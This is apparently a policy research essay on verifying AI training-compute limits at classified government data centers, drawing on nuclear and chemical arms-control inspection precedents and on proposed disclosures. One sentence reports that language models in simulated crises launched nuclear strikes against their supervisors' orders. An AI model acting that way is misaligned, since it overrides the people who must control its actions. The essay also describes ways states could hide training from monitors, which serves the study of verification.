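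A classified network's isolation, or air gap, helps the verifier by leaving fewer cables to watch, but it also rules out some remote checks, such as sending a chip a question at a random moment and timing its reply. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors instead read the devices' logs on site under escort, as nuclear inspectors do. Visits would have to be frequent, because under the strictest proposed limit an inspector who came once a month would learn of a violation only after the model was finished.

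People also carry data across air gaps by hand. A finished model fits on a portable drive, and the recorder on the cables would not detect it. Someone the verifier trusts would therefore have to search an intelligence agency's staff as they left work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone monitors the building for this, but leave the method to others.

If no combination of methods gives enough assurance, the draft treaty would require the state to switch the chips off and let inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stay off. The agency would then lose its translations, and few governments would accept that during a crisis.

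## What do inspections of secret weapons and reactors show?

Inspectors have checked secret military objects, mostly in nuclear arms control, and sometimes without learning the secrets. They succeeded where they could count objects or measure a physical property that the owner couldn't easily change. Inspectors could count the chips in a classified AI cluster, but what those chips compute can change within minutes. The closest precedent is a rule that lets a state take uranium out of international inspection to fuel its submarines, which is also one of the least tested.

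### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the only difference they could rely on was that the SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 carried three.

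A warhead's design is secret, but warheads give off fast neutrons that pass through a missile canister. In the summer of 1989, an American team set benchmarks by measuring these neutrons at two Soviet bases, one for each type of missile, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At later inspections, the inspectors cleared a missile if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, regardless of the readings.

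Three warheads of the same kind would give off about three times as many neutrons as one. This wide margin let inspectors use a crude measurement, which helped to protect the design. Later treaties also let the inspected side vet the instruments. Before inspectors first used radiation equipment under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they had to hand over one of each piece, except the calibration source, for the other side to buy or examine. The US Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out this rule.

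More complicated equipment caused more trouble. CargoScan, a machine at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, was supposed to scan every departing railcar that carried a missile. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that its complexity and long negotiations over details delayed it, and that opponents of the treaty in Washington cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace.

Both countries had destroyed all their declared INF missiles by the end of May 1991, and inspections ended ten years later, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia displayed the missile's canister in January 2019 and gave its range as 480 kilometers, just under the limit, but nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States left the treaty that August. In *The INF Treaty and New START*, Schneider (2026) blames decades of Russian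 deceit and American credulity. An AI agreement with a capability threshold would face the same difficulty as the range dispute, because inspectors can't tell what a model can do by looking at the computer that holds it.

A verifier could imitate the neutron benchmarks by recording a hall's power use during known training and known inference. But chips can switch from inference to training after the inspectors leave, while an SS-25 could not become an SS-20, so the verifier would have to measure continuously. If the equivalent of opening the canister is reading an agency's intercepts, it would be unacceptable, and the parties would have to agree in advance on another way to resolve a doubtful reading, such as re-running a sample of the work on a trusted computer.

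### Attributes and templates

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a result such as pass or fail. It can check the object against a few public criteria, called attributes, such as whether it contains more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. It can also compare the object with a template, which is a set of measurements from a reference warhead. A lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon could pass an attribute check. A template could expose it, but both sides have to accept the reference warhead as genuine, and someone has to protect its secret measurements.

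The Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002 chose attributes. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs around the world, wanted to put plutonium from weapons under permanent monitoring while it was still in classified shapes. Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project. As Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recounts, the experts first looked for a measurement that inspectors could take freely without picking up anything classified, and found none. They settled on sensitive measurements behind a barrier, which would answer three questions:

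- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Does it hold at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does?
- Is the mass above an agreed minimum?

The parties decided not to verify that the objects were warheads or parts of warheads, because doing so would have put more secrets at risk. Their working standard was to detect the loss of about 1 percent of the monitored stock. If ten of 1,000 containers were false, inspectors would have to measure about 260 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A 1 percent standard would be far too loose for AI, because that share of the world's AI chips would be enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

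By November 2001 the two countries had almost agreed on a model contract with the IAEA. In 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it, leaving each state to make its own agreement with the IAEA. Neither did. The working group had found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. Shea attributes the end of the project to the new Bush and Putin administrations, which supported it less than their predecessors had. Scientists demonstrated a prototype of the device in 2009, but no treaty has used an information barrier on warheads.

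In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a template check in which the inspector never records anything secret. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a bank of detectors, each of which the host has secretly loaded with a starting count. If a genuine warhead would let about 300 neutrons through to a certain detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to about 1,000 and produces a blank image, so a pattern in the image indicates a fake.

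The host could cheat by loading the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. It therefore has to prepare two sets that should be identical, and the inspector randomly picks which set to use on the reference warhead. A doctored set has a 50 percent chance of being used on the reference warhead, which would expose the fraud. After ten rounds, the chance of cheating undetected is below 0.1 percent. Researchers have tested the idea on small metal cubes, but not on warheads.

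Attribute checks work less well on AI models than on plutonium. A verifier can measure the mass of plutonium in a container, but no instrument can determine from a model's finished parameters how many operations went into training it, so the verifier has to observe the training or check records of it. Template checks work better on models than on nuclear items, because the digital fingerprints of two files either match or don't, while radiation readings always vary a little. But a match shows only that the model is the declared one, and someone still has to establish that it was within the limit.

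It is easier to prove that a warhead is absent, because the host has no design to protect. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes neutron detectors that American inspectors used in Russia to confirm that objects were not nuclear. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), a field exercise by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), tested similar checks at a storage site under an imagined agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from such sites. A state could likewise show that some classified data centers hold few or no AI chips. If the National Security Agency's Utah site contains few, for example, inspectors could confirm this without seeing what its other computers do.

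### Uranium that inspectors may not follow

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty forbids them from building nuclear weapons but allows them to power submarines with reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, negotiated in the early 1970s, therefore contains an exemption for such military uses. The same provision is Article 14 in Australia's agreement.

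Under the text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the state tells the IAEA that it will use some material for a permitted military purpose. It declares that this use breaks no earlier promise to use the material peacefully, and that the material will not go into weapons while it is exempt. The two sides specify, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it neither approves the military activity nor receives classified information about it.

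A state can thus keep a military secret without leaving the regime. While the material is exempt from inspection, however, inspectors know only its quantity and must rely on the state's promise. The procedure is also untested. As of May 2025 no state had concluded such an arrangement, according to a Chinese paper in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025).

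Australia may be the first. Under the AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States, announced in 2021, it plans to acquire eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Their fuel will be weapons-grade uranium. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, notes that the agency considers 25 kilograms of such uranium enough for one bomb. In a document that the IAEA circulated, critics of AUKUS put the total at 4 tonnes, which would be enough for 160 bombs, or 20 per submarine.

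The safeguards plan for Australia's submarines relies on how hard it would be to remove the reactor fuel and use it in a weapon. Australia told the IAEA that the reactors would arrive as complete, welded units (IAEA, 2022). Removing the fuel would be extremely difficult and would disable the submarine. The fuel would also need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, and Australia has no plant for this and says it will not seek one. Inspectors can therefore check that the submarines still run and that no such plant exists, and learn a good deal without looking inside the reactor.

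The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that inspectors have already visited a naval base and the planned construction site, collected environmental samples and studied satellite images. Talks between Australia and the agency cover advance notice of fuel deliveries, checks before the fuel is exempted from safeguards, and when safeguards resume. Australia, Britain and the United States have agreed that no fuel will go to Australia until the arrangement is in place, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The talks were still going on five years after the AUKUS announcement. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain promised that the arrangement would go to the IAEA's board once Australia and the agency had agreed on it.

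Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, calls the exemption a loophole. Inspectors would lose track of tonnes of nuclear material that they would normally follow from place to place, and a later Australian government could reverse the promise not to build processing plants. Rauf also fears the precedent. Brazil, which is developing a submarine that runs on low-enriched uranium, has also invoked the exemption, and in late 2025 South Korea became the third such country to seek nuclear submarines. In 2004 the IAEA found that South Korea had failed to report experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. A country that enriches its own fuel, as Brazil does, may have more ways to divert it than one that receives sealed reactors.

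At a workshop that China held in Vienna in 2025, participants asked who decides which information is classified, how anyone can verify a submarine at sea, and whether the supplier will let inspectors measure the fuel before it goes into the reactor. Some suggested information barriers, and others thought the IAEA could settle the matter in confidential talks with Australia. The AUKUS governments call China's campaign against the submarines political, and China does have a military interest in obstructing them. But the question about classification is fair, because a state that alone decides what is secret can use secrecy to avoid checks.

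The two sides might swap arguments in negotiations over AI. China wants common rules that all IAEA members help to write. The AUKUS governments reject a single model for all countries and defend confidential talks between each state and the inspectors (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). If Washington later asked for detailed access to Chinese military data centers, Beijing could cite the AUKUS position in response.

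### An exemption for classified chips

An AI agreement could contain a similar exemption. A state would withdraw a declared number of chips from ordinary checks so that it could use them for intelligence or military work. It would promise not to train beyond the threshold and let the verifier count the chips as they entered and left.

| Submarine fuel | Classified chips | Where the comparison fails |
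|---|---|---|
| The state reports the quantity and composition of exempt fuel | The state reports the number and type of exempt chips | New chips are faster, so a limit on their number soon goes out of date |
| The reactor arrives as a welded unit | Racks arrive sealed, with connections too slow to train one model across many racks | One modern rack could break the strictest proposed limit |
| Inspectors look for a plant that could turn the fuel into bomb material | Inspectors look for undeclared data centers | The exempt chips can break the limit without any other site |
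| Safeguards resume when the fuel returns to peaceful use | Ordinary checks resume when the chips return to civilian use | The forbidden model can leave earlier, as a file |

The third row matters most. A state that wanted to make a bomb from submarine fuel would have to disable a submarine and process the fuel elsewhere, and inspectors might notice either step. A state that already has the chips in a hall needs no further step, so the amount of exempt material matters much more for AI.

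The parties could cap the exempt computing power so that reaching the threshold would take at least a year. At 40 percent utilization, that would allow about 8,000 H100s under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, or 450 of Nvidia's Rubin chips if they use 8-bit arithmetic. Under the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴, it would allow 80 H100s or four Rubin chips. Even the loosest, 10²⁷, would allow only about 80,000 H100s, fewer than the 100,000 chips that Amazon and Nvidia plan to supply to the American government for classified work. The cap would have to cover all exempt halls together, because a state could move a partly trained model from one to another.

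A cap would also do no more than delay a violation, because the state could continue the same run the following year. The parties could reduce this risk with a narrower exemption than the one for submarines. It would exempt prompts, documents and outputs from inspection but still require chip counts and power meters. The verifier would learn nothing about the intelligence work but would have some evidence about whether the chips were training a model.

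### Inspection with the screens off

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including a military base. Under managed access, the host may limit what the inspectors see. It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict sample analysis to testing for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they pick at random. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

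Much of this would work in a data hall. With the screens off and labels covered, inspectors could count racks, trace cables and check the seals on a power meter without seeing any of the data.

The timing of these inspections suits hardware better than software. The convention lets the host keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, though the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving during that time. Traces of a nerve agent can remain on walls and in soil for longer, but a state could delete a model in minutes. It would struggle to get 10,000 chips past a watched gate. Inspectors with managed access could therefore confirm how many chips a hall has, but they would probably arrive too late to catch a forbidden training run.

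No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well one would work at a secret site. Inspectors' experience comes mainly from declared chemical plants and weapons depots. American law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the United States expects other members to honor the same obligation. An AI agreement that allowed similar refusals would lose most of its value at classified sites.

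The Trilateral Initiative planned managed access for plants that would turn secret weapons parts into ordinary nuclear material. Inspectors would enter once a year to confirm that no warhead parts were accumulating and that the walls had no undeclared openings. The participants concluded that both sides would have to agree on the architectural plans before construction. Rearranging an existing intelligence headquarters would be much harder, but the United States is only now building its large classified data centers, so it could still put the chips in a separate hall with few cables and no analysts' desks.

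### Baselines and joint tests

Inspectors also need a baseline to compare their findings with. Before INF inspections began, the two governments exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and bases, and the benchmark readings of 1989 added physical measurements. No state has given a rival a list of its AI chips. A first declaration would be hard to check because most of the chips would already be in place, but later inspectors could compare their findings with it.

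Joint testing of inspection equipment may be too slow for AI. The experts of the Trilateral Initiative could spend six years on their methods because plutonium does not change. In six years, a military might replace its chips twice and its models a dozen times. An instrument that both governments had approved for one generation of chips might be useless for the next. This favors equipment that works the same way with any chip, such as seals, cameras and meters on the power supply.

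The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it is to verify a ban on something that can't be counted. It bans the possession of germs and toxins for hostile purposes but allows protective and peaceful work with the same microbes and equipment. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and secretly ran a huge weapons program for the next two decades. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections.

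Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, attribute this failure to the mix of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the many peaceful uses of biology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly. Their comparison fits algorithm research, which a few people can do on a few chips, better than it fits large training runs, since a run of 10²⁶ operations still takes thousands of chips, which a verifier can count. If better algorithms and faster chips make it possible to train dangerous models on a single rack, a compute threshold will be about as hard to verify as a ban on germ weapons.

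### Do nuclear precedents mislead?

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, use nuclear arms control as their main model but also list reasons to doubt the comparison. Governments built nuclear weapons, while companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical infrastructure, whereas advances in AI can come from small laboratories. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, but researchers have no agreed method for predicting whether a model will do harm.

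In simulated crises, language models have escalated conflicts and launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. A government might therefore promise restraint in good faith and still be unable to guarantee that its own model will comply. Inspectors can confirm that a state has dismantled a missile, but they cannot confirm that a military model will follow instructions in a war.

These objections are strong against capability thresholds and agreements about how military AI behaves, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, which require chips, power and buildings. Fujimoto and Benz themselves suggest testing whether compute limits could apply to military AI alone, because they hypothesize that compute tracks risk more closely there than in AI generally. Such a limit would avoid burdening civilian companies, but it would require inspections where states resist them most,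 and a state could train the model at a civilian company and then copy it to military systems.

Other critics believe that arms control fails for political reasons, whatever the technology. Fujimoto and Benz cite one who considers it futile because it cannot change conflicting interests. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gives this view some support. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two states had working instruments and decades of experience counting each other's missiles, but these could not preserve the treaty once relations broke down.

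Having better instruments ready can matter when governments want a deal, though they would not have saved New START. The Trilateral Initiative spent five years working out its methods and had almost reached agreement when its political support disappeared. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research now, though they concede that the time for an agreement may not have come.

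## What do governments disclose now, and what more could they disclose?

Governments disclose almost nothing about the computing they do on classified networks. The public rules for frontier AI rarely require them to, because most either exempt military and national security work or apply only to the company that built the model. A state could disclose much more without exposing its intelligence work, but the disclosures that are easiest for it to make also provide the weakest evidence.

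### Where the public rules stop

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. But the Act covers a system that a ministry also uses for civilian work.

The EU AI Act already gives the European Commission access to information that a rival state would want, the amount of compute used to train commercial models. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission, because the Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. The developer must also record the training compute and show the Commission that record on request. These requirements do not apply to Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for American agencies and does not sell in Europe.

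The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets each member exempt activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. Neither the convention nor the EU's AI Act requires a government to report that it is using an exemption. By contrast, a state that withdraws uranium from nuclear inspections to fuel submarines has to tell inspectors how much it is withdrawing.

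In the United States, most civilian agencies must publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. State laws apply to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report before it supplies a new or substantially modified frontier model to anyone else. An intelligence agency would seem to count as "anyone else", so the law might cover a government-only version. However, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets developers redact whatever national security requires. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, but states have little power to force the disclosure of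 federal secrets.

### A secret threshold

The US government is now setting a capability threshold of its own, but the tests behind it are classified. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop the tests, which measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

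The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the review to work like a classified intelligence function, with "advanced cyber capabilities" defined within it instead of through public rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which gives developers some reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement is.

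The order has two shortcomings for a rival. China can't promise to stay below a threshold it can't read, so an agreement would need a different test or a shared version of this one. The order also focuses on models that developers plan to release, and doesn't require anyone to assess what an agency turns a model into afterward.

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the agencies' own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum tells them to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems are reliable, controllable and lawful. It also directs military, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centers. Broader access will increase classified inference. Better security may make American data centers harder to sabotage, and supporters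 of MAIM wanted states to avoid protecting data centers in this way. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was also developing secret safety measures with AI companies while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

### What developers report

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major commercial model. Anthropic announced Claude Gov without one and said only that the model had undergone the same safety testing as its other models. A commercial model's report is a poor substitute because the government-only version refuses requests less often and runs with weaker monitoring.

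Federal testing has not filled this gap in public disclosure. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover other frontier developers.

A developer could publish the number of operations it used to turn a commercial model into the government-only version. A rival would then know whether the agency had received a lightly adjusted copy or something closer to a new model, but would learn nothing about the users. The number would not cover training that the agency did after delivery. Anthropic can't see how the military uses a deployed Claude, so only the government could report on that period.

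### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that September produced the first official texts. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue as the seventh outcome. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries will also conclude a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them "as soon as possible".

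The American fact sheet is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI passage, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same as the Chinese one but uses "super intelligence" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text says "AI". The difference is harmless here, but a limit on training would need both governments to define "training" the same way.

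Berkowitz also notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither text mentions compute, classified networks or inspections.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in a November 10 speech that he expects the United States and China to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

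Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A system that picks targets for a single drone would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second. The understanding seems to go beyond what President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

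Neither government has published terms for verifying any of these commitments. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on November 28 that neither side had explained how the November understanding would work. Even with an explanation, outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because a missile strike looks the same whether or not an officer approved it. The understanding restricts how militaries use models but does not limit how they train them. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

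Trade policy is making China's computing harder to count. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy, because it wants to build its own. Foreign companies have records of the chips that Chinese firms buy from Nvidia or rent abroad, but the records of Huawei chips installed in China are mostly in China.

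### Six possible disclosures

A state that wanted to reassure its rival could choose among six disclosures, listed here from the least to the most intrusive.

| Disclosure | What it proves | What secret it costs | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge that no government-only model exceeds the threshold | Nothing by itself, but a violation becomes a broken promise | That the state has no secret model above the limit | No government; the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bind governments too |
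| Total classified compute in broad bands | The most the state could train in a given time, if the figure is true | The rough scale of its secret computing | Baker and colleagues propose a more exact version, given in confidence |
| List of large sites | That any large site missing from the list is a violation | Which buildings do secret work | Baker and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |
| Training kept apart from secret operations | That any training in the operational halls is a violation, if the rule is checked | How the state organizes its work | Scher and Thiergart |
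| Sealed power meters | Whether ordinary large-scale training is probably going on | When the site is busy, unless the meter reports only alarms | Kimpson, Baker and Graham |
| Managed inspection | How many chips there are and how they are connected | The layout and some of the security | Baker and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |

A pledge that no government-only model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could be false on the day a government signed it. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. If an agency fine-tuned that model on a billion tokens of secret reports, it would add roughly a millionth of the original compute. But California's way of counting includes the original compute, so the agency would have a government-only model well above 10²⁶. It would be better to promise that no agency has trained a model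 from scratch or added more than a stated number of operations, such as 10²³, to any model it received.

Bands are most informative for small programs. At 40 percent utilization, a state with fewer than 1,000 H100s on its classified networks would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000, it would need about a month. The bands should measure total computing speed rather than the number of chips, because one Nvidia Rubin chip is about four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The United States already makes a similar disclosure about money, since the law has required it since 2007 to publish the total of its national intelligence budget each year, but not what the money buys. China would also learn little from an American band, because Amazon and Nvidia have already announced 100,000 chips for classified work.

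A site list reveals least about facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, because satellites would find those buildings anyway. But it would still show which buildings are classified. A classified hall that looks like every other Amazon data center is partly protected by its anonymity, and a rival planning sabotage would want its address. The parties could exchange the list in confidence, but each would still be giving it to the state most likely to misuse it.

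Separating training from operations may provide the most verification for the secrecy given up. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep their chips off military bases. A government that can't do this could still do all its fine-tuning in a small annex. An annex with 72 H100s could fine-tune a hundred versions of a model, one for each compartment of secrets, in 24 days, but would need 110 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The Pentagon could then train on classified data, as it plans to, without putting large-scale training and secret operations in the same building. However, the draft treaty sets a much lower ceiling for older models, 10²³ FLOP, which even this annex could break in 40 days. Staff would also have to carry secret data into the annex and finished parameters out of it, which would give spies another opportunity.

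### A 300-megawatt site declared as inference only

Suppose a state declares that a 300-megawatt classified data center only runs finished models, and satellite images confirm the size of the site. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, it could hold 120,000 Rubin chips, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in six days with 16-bit arithmetic. About 7,200 of them, or 6 percent, could do the same in 100 days. The state could therefore use the other 94 percent as declared and still hide a violation.

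If the state also pledges that it has not trained beyond the threshold, its rival has hardly any more reason to believe that the site complies. But the pledge puts a specific denial on record. If a technician later reports a training run, the government can't dismiss the report as a misunderstanding about what it had promised.

Next the state declares that its classified networks have between 300,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents in total. A site full of Rubin chips would account for about 485,000 of these. With 1 million, the state could perform 10²⁶ operations in three days, so the declaration doesn't assure its rival that it is staying within that limit. But the rival can test the declaration. If its analysts trace 2 million H100-equivalents to the state's military and intelligence agencies, they know that the declaration is false.

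If a list names this site and two smaller ones, the analysts can also check for unlisted sites. Any fourth large site they find is a violation, whatever it is used for. They can't learn from the list what happens inside the three buildings.

The state then moves all its fine-tuning to an annex and promises that no parameters will change at the main site. The verifier no longer has to measure how much training takes place there, since any training would break the promise. The state can support the promise by connecting the main site's racks with slow cables. Racks that train a model together have to exchange updates, and an update for 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, one exchange would take four and a half hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations has about 10 million steps if each step covers 16 million tokens,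 so exchanging updates after every step would take more than 5,000 years.

A cheater would use a training method that exchanges updates less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, the transfers would still take more than ten years, although compressing the updates would shorten that. Slow cables would hardly affect translation, because a rack of 72 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second produces only about 5 megabits of text a second. An agency that analyzes satellite images would need faster cables. Slow cables would not enforce the draft treaty's limits, because one rack can exceed even the higher limit, 10²⁴ for new models, on its own.

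A sealed meter at the edge of the site would give the verifier its first independent evidence about what the chips are doing. But a run that used 6 percent of the chips would make up only about 6 percent of the site's electrical load, and researchers have not tested the detector on shares below 20 percent. The verifier could install twenty meters, one for every 15 megawatts. A run confined to one section would then stand out, but the state could spread it evenly so that it again made up only 6 percent of the load at each meter. Spreading the run this way would require fast cables between the sections.

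Inspectors could look for such cables with the screens switched off, and could choose records for the agency to re-run on a trusted computer. If they found nothing wrong, the rival could be fairly confident that nobody had used this site to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

The site could still contribute to a violation elsewhere while running only inference. Its models could generate a trillion tokens of training data for a student model, which at about four bytes per token is 4 terabytes and fits on one portable drive. They could also generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning in another building. An "inference only" declaration should therefore include a promise not to use the outputs for training, and the verifier would have to check the data that goes into the annex as well as the computing done there.

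### Objections to disclosure

Military planners can object that every disclosure helps an enemy by showing where to strike or how far behind the state is. The weaker side often worries more about the second. If China declared a low band, it might invite pressure, and if it promised that no secret model exceeds the threshold, it would lose any benefit from its rivals' uncertainty about whether one does. Wide bands reduce this problem but don't remove it. Planners can also object that a war might force them to train at a site they had declared as inference only. An agreement could let them do so after giving notice, but giving notice during a crisis could itself provoke an attack.

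American planners also complain that their country already discloses far more than China. Its companies announce their contracts, and its courts publish evidence about them. A unilateral declaration could widen the gap. This is a good argument for disclosing site lists, and anything more intrusive, only if China does the same. It is a weaker argument against a band or a pledge, because either would confirm what China can largely work out from press releases.

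Developers worry about trade secrets, because the exact compute behind a model, combined with its test scores, shows competitors how efficient the developer's methods are. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies that join the review under Executive Order 14409 may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that a government collection of this information would attract attackers. A rival state would only need to know that the compute added for the government version was below a limit. European law already allows a regulator to keep the full figure confidential.

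Treaty skeptics think that declarations bind only honest governments. They can point out that the public learned of the leaders' November understanding through a television interview, in which Bessent also called for American laboratories to keep their lead over China. False reassurance is a more serious danger, because a government that believes an untrue pledge may watch less carefully.

The skeptics are right that in the example, a pledge, a band and a site list would not rule out a violation at a 300-megawatt site, even if the band and the list were accurate. A government should keep spying as before and use such declarations to decide what to look for. A false declaration also takes some effort to maintain, because the state has to keep it consistent with satellite images, chip sales and whatever its own employees know. Declarations are therefore worth having, but a government should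 not halt its own program in exchange for them.

### Starting with confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures, such as the incident channel, are small steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting what either may own. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that some experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the mistrust. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the working-level and military contacts suggest an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set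 up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The reasons for starting with a communication channel are mostly practical. It requires only officials who will answer it, whereas inspections require instruments that nobody has finished developing, and a limit requires a political bargain that neither government is seeking. A channel could also address a danger that MAIM creates. If a large training run fails for no obvious reason, the state that owns it may suspect sabotage. A channel would give the rival state a quick way to deny involvement, although the denial might be false.

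The two governments could next agree to notify each other before they open a large classified data center, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to do before launching long-range missiles. The rival would then know that the cleared land in its satellite images was part of a planned project rather than a sudden surge. The announcing state would give up little secrecy if the site was too big to hide.

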